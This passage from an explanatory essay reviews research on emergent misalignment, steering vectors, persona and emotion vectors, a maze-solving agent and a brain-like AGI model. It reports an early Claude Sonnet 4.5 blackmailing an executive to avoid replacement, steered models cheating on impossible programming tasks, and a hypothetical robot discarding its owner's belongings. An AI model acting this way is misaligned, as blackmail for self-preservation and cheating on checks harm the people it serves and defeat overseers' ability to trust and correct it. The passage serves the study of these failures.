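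In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, nearly twice the highest rate they got from training. Most features did not have this effect. When the team steered with 50 features per model, drawn at random from those that training had changed most, the average rate was at most 0.2 percent. Even among the features they had picked for their apparent meaning, only a fifth caused misalignment. Similarly, most brain damage leads to no new desire.

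A *persona vector* is a simpler kind of steering vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to be evil, then to be kind, and used the difference between its activations in the two cases as the vector. They argued that narrow training shifts a model along such vectors, which could explain why such training changes its behavior so broadly.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made similar vectors for emotions. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Then they asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair from a set of 64, and gave each activity a score like a chess rating.

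Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. By the Elo formula used in chess, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time over an alternative would be chosen about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile." The change needed no new learning, so it looks like a change of gain. But the intervention was not small, because each vector was half as long as the model's typical activations.

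Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It could learn from the company's emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with another AI system. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of such tests, but the released version rarely does. The "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and the "calm" vector made it less common.

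Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which is consistent with release if nervousness had been holding the model back. Moderately strengthening the "angry" vector increased blackmail too, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. On impossible programming tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning.

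None of this shows that the vectors created a new aim. The scenario already included a threat and a means of blackmail, and the model sometimes resorted to blackmail without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current or next few words, and they found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity. They stress that the results do not imply the model feels anything.

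### The maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied and redirected a much simpler network, which had 3.5 million parameters and had learned to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

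The team examined 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted its choice 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for always guessing "cheese". The network apparently had at least two goals, and the layout helped determine which one it pursued.

The network has 32,768 activations about halfway through, arranged in 128 grids called channels. Each grid works roughly like a map of the maze, and in eleven of them the activity peaked where the cheese was. When the team set one activation in one of these channels to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they could not send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. In a follow-up,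 *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, adding the same number to every activation in a channel could redirect an agent completely.

After the edit, the network probably still pursued the cheese but represented it in the wrong place, because the edited channels track the cheese's position. This can look like a new goal because a false belief can have the same effect on behavior. A man who wants cheese and wrongly thinks it is in the cellar will go to the cellar.

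The same ambiguity affects emotion steering. The "desperate" vector might make a model pursue its own survival more strongly or represent its situation as more urgent than it is. Researchers could partly separate these possibilities by asking a steered model factual questions, such as how much time remains before its replacement. If its answers stay accurate while its choices change, a false belief is a less likely explanation.

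### New motives or old characters

Before its training on insecure code, GPT-4o had learned to predict a great deal of human writing, which contains many villains. The insecure code may have taught it a new motive or brought out a character it could already imitate.

Wang and colleagues favor the second explanation. In their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during *pretraining*, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. If researchers then train it to give bad advice, it can easily reduce its errors by imitating a character who gives bad advice. Training strengthens that imitation, so the model also shows more of the character's other habits.

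Several findings support this. The toxic-persona feature could already produce the behavior in the original GPT-4o. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model received only a score, which contains too little information to specify a whole set of harmful attitudes. Some models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

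*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence, because its experiments did not change the model's weights. The researchers placed eight examples of risky advice in the text the model read before each question. About a third of the scored answers were misaligned when the examples were presented as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with about 1 percent when the same advice was presented as documents. Since the content was the same, the model's response depended on whether the text prompted it to continue in the same role.

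But a model's ability to imitate a villain is not a suppressed desire, any more than a novelist's ability to write one is, so this is not release in the sense that applies to patients. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It misbehaved in a few narrow areas, with a score of 7 percent, but became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice. If safety training had been suppressing a harmful character, this version should have been broadly misaligned from the start. Rao and colleagues likewise found that their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to harmful requests much as before.

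A change of gain fits these results better than a newly taught want does. Training seems to strengthen a pattern the model already had, and many behaviors change together. If training had only taught a new want, the changes should have stayed closer to the car advice or insecure code that the researchers trained the model to produce.

Retraining may not remove everything a model has learned. After Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned model on good health advice, it almost stopped giving malicious answers, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model they had retrained on secure code. This suggests that the bad examples had taught a narrow habit of writing insecure code and also strengthened a broader character, which a little unrelated training could weaken again.

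Li and colleagues reject the idea of a single evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 questions was from the training examples. The trained model's answers tended to be less harmful the further a question was from those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training set. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such trend on average.

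One of the four models that Li and colleagues compared differed greatly from the average, because the evil instruction produced as clear a trend in it as the training did (−0.66 and −0.65). A character could also respond more strongly to some questions than to others, as an angry person may be rude at work but not to his children. The gradual decline with distance is therefore evidence against a character that takes over completely, but not against one that appears to varying degrees.

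Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a shared character. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time, and the rate fell to 1.3 percent when they removed the direction in its activations that they had linked to its misalignment. When they instead removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3 percent. Different training sets can thus change a model in different ways. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, also cut misalignment by about half on average.

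To find where the characters came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably misalign models, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Training on such stories is evidently not enough, and either the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written text also matters.

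Researchers could test this more decisively by pretraining one model on ordinary text and another on text without villains or malicious advice, then giving both the same narrow set of bad examples. If only the first became broadly misaligned, the character must have come from pretraining. If both did, the bad examples would have created something new. Removing every villain from a pretraining dataset is nearly impossible, but even partial removal should weaken the effect if the character comes from pretraining.

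Such an experiment would still not show whether the model has acquired a motive. To test that, researchers would have to put the model in unfamiliar situations where it could not rely on imitating a stock villain, block its first route to a harmful result, and see whether it finds another.

### A brain with a learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, is less concerned with language models, which get much of their behavior from human text, than with future AI systems that would learn the way he thinks the brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which he estimates at more than 90 percent of the brain, includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and the striatum. It starts out empty and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, whose circuits come from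 evolution. According to *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, all human motives, including kindness toward others, ultimately come from these innate circuits.

For example, a baby does not know what a cake is. When she first tastes one, innate circuits that evolved to respond to sugar send a reward to the learning subsystem, which connects the reward with the sight of the cake. As she learns about bakeries, recipes and birthdays over the years, her response to sugar develops into more specific desires, and as an adult she may drive across town for a particular cake.

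In an AI system of this kind, programmers would write a *reward function* to do the job of the innate circuits, and the system would learn the rest. Byrnes therefore thinks the design of this function is critical to the system's safety. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports a similar division. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, measures of error that train different parts of the cortex.

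### Three faults in a brain-like AI

Suppose a household robot's reward function rewards tidy rooms, and the robot has learned from experience how valuable various actions are. It also has a check that blocks any plan its owner would probably object to, unless the plan seems valuable enough.

A fault in the *reward function* might add a reward whenever the robot puts something in the trash. As in the worked example, the robot would gradually come to value throwing things away, and this learned desire could remain after the fault was repaired. But if the robot plans by working out what reward each imagined outcome would bring, the fault would affect its choices at once, much as the rats approached the salt lever as soon as their bodies lacked sodium.

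A fault in the *learned values* could directly raise the stored value of throwing things away. The robot would immediately start discarding things, as it would after a change of gain. But its reward function still works, so ordinary experience can correct the fault as long as the robot keeps learning.

A fault in the *check* would let through plans that the robot already favored. To tidy a room, the robot might throw out a stack of old newspapers that its owner wants to keep, but it would have no reason to throw out the dishes. It should stop throwing out the newspapers once the check is repaired. But if it had meanwhile learned that rooms without newspapers bring a large reward, it might value the plan highly enough that it passes even the repaired check.

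| Faulty part | If the robot no longer learns | If it keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No effect, unless the robot consults it when planning | A new want grows and can outlast the repair |
| Learned values | The change remains until someone corrects it | Experience can correct the change |
| Check on plans | The behavior ends with the repair | The robot may find a reward it goes on pursuing |

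Whether an AI system learns continually therefore matters a great deal. Language models mostly keep the same weights while people use them, so once researchers remove a steering vector, its effects remain only in what the model has already written. If a steered model has made a threat, that threat will still be in its context when it writes its next message.

If a system learns from everything it does, a fault that lasts one afternoon could leave it with a lasting desire. Unlike surgeons, its engineers can restore an earlier copy of its memory. But they would need to know when the fault began, because any copy made after that might also contain the new desire.

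### Objections to the two-part model

Researchers disagree about how much of the cortex starts out empty, and the patients' cases do little to settle the question. The pediatrician's tumor pressed on both the hypothalamus and the orbitofrontal cortex, so it could have disturbed either the innate circuits or what he had learned. The schoolteacher's tumor seems to have affected only the cortex. On Byrnes's model, it would have altered learned values or restraint, but the case would look the same if some motives were innate to the cortex.

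The model may also separate values from restraint too sharply. A robot could hold back because it has learned to expect its owner's anger, without any separate mechanism for restraint. Damaging that expectation would damage a learned value, although an observer would see a loss of restraint. The same may be true of people who hold back from fear of shame or punishment.

A more practical objection is that future AI systems may not resemble the brain in this way. Byrnes does not consider today's language models general intelligence, and he thinks their good test results hide large gaps in their ability to plan and act on their own over long periods. But if more capable systems develop from language models, many of their motives could come from human text, with rewards only adjusting them afterwards. Someone who examined only the reward function in OpenAI's reinforcement learning experiments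 would not have predicted such broad misalignment, because its breadth probably came from what the model had already learned about people.
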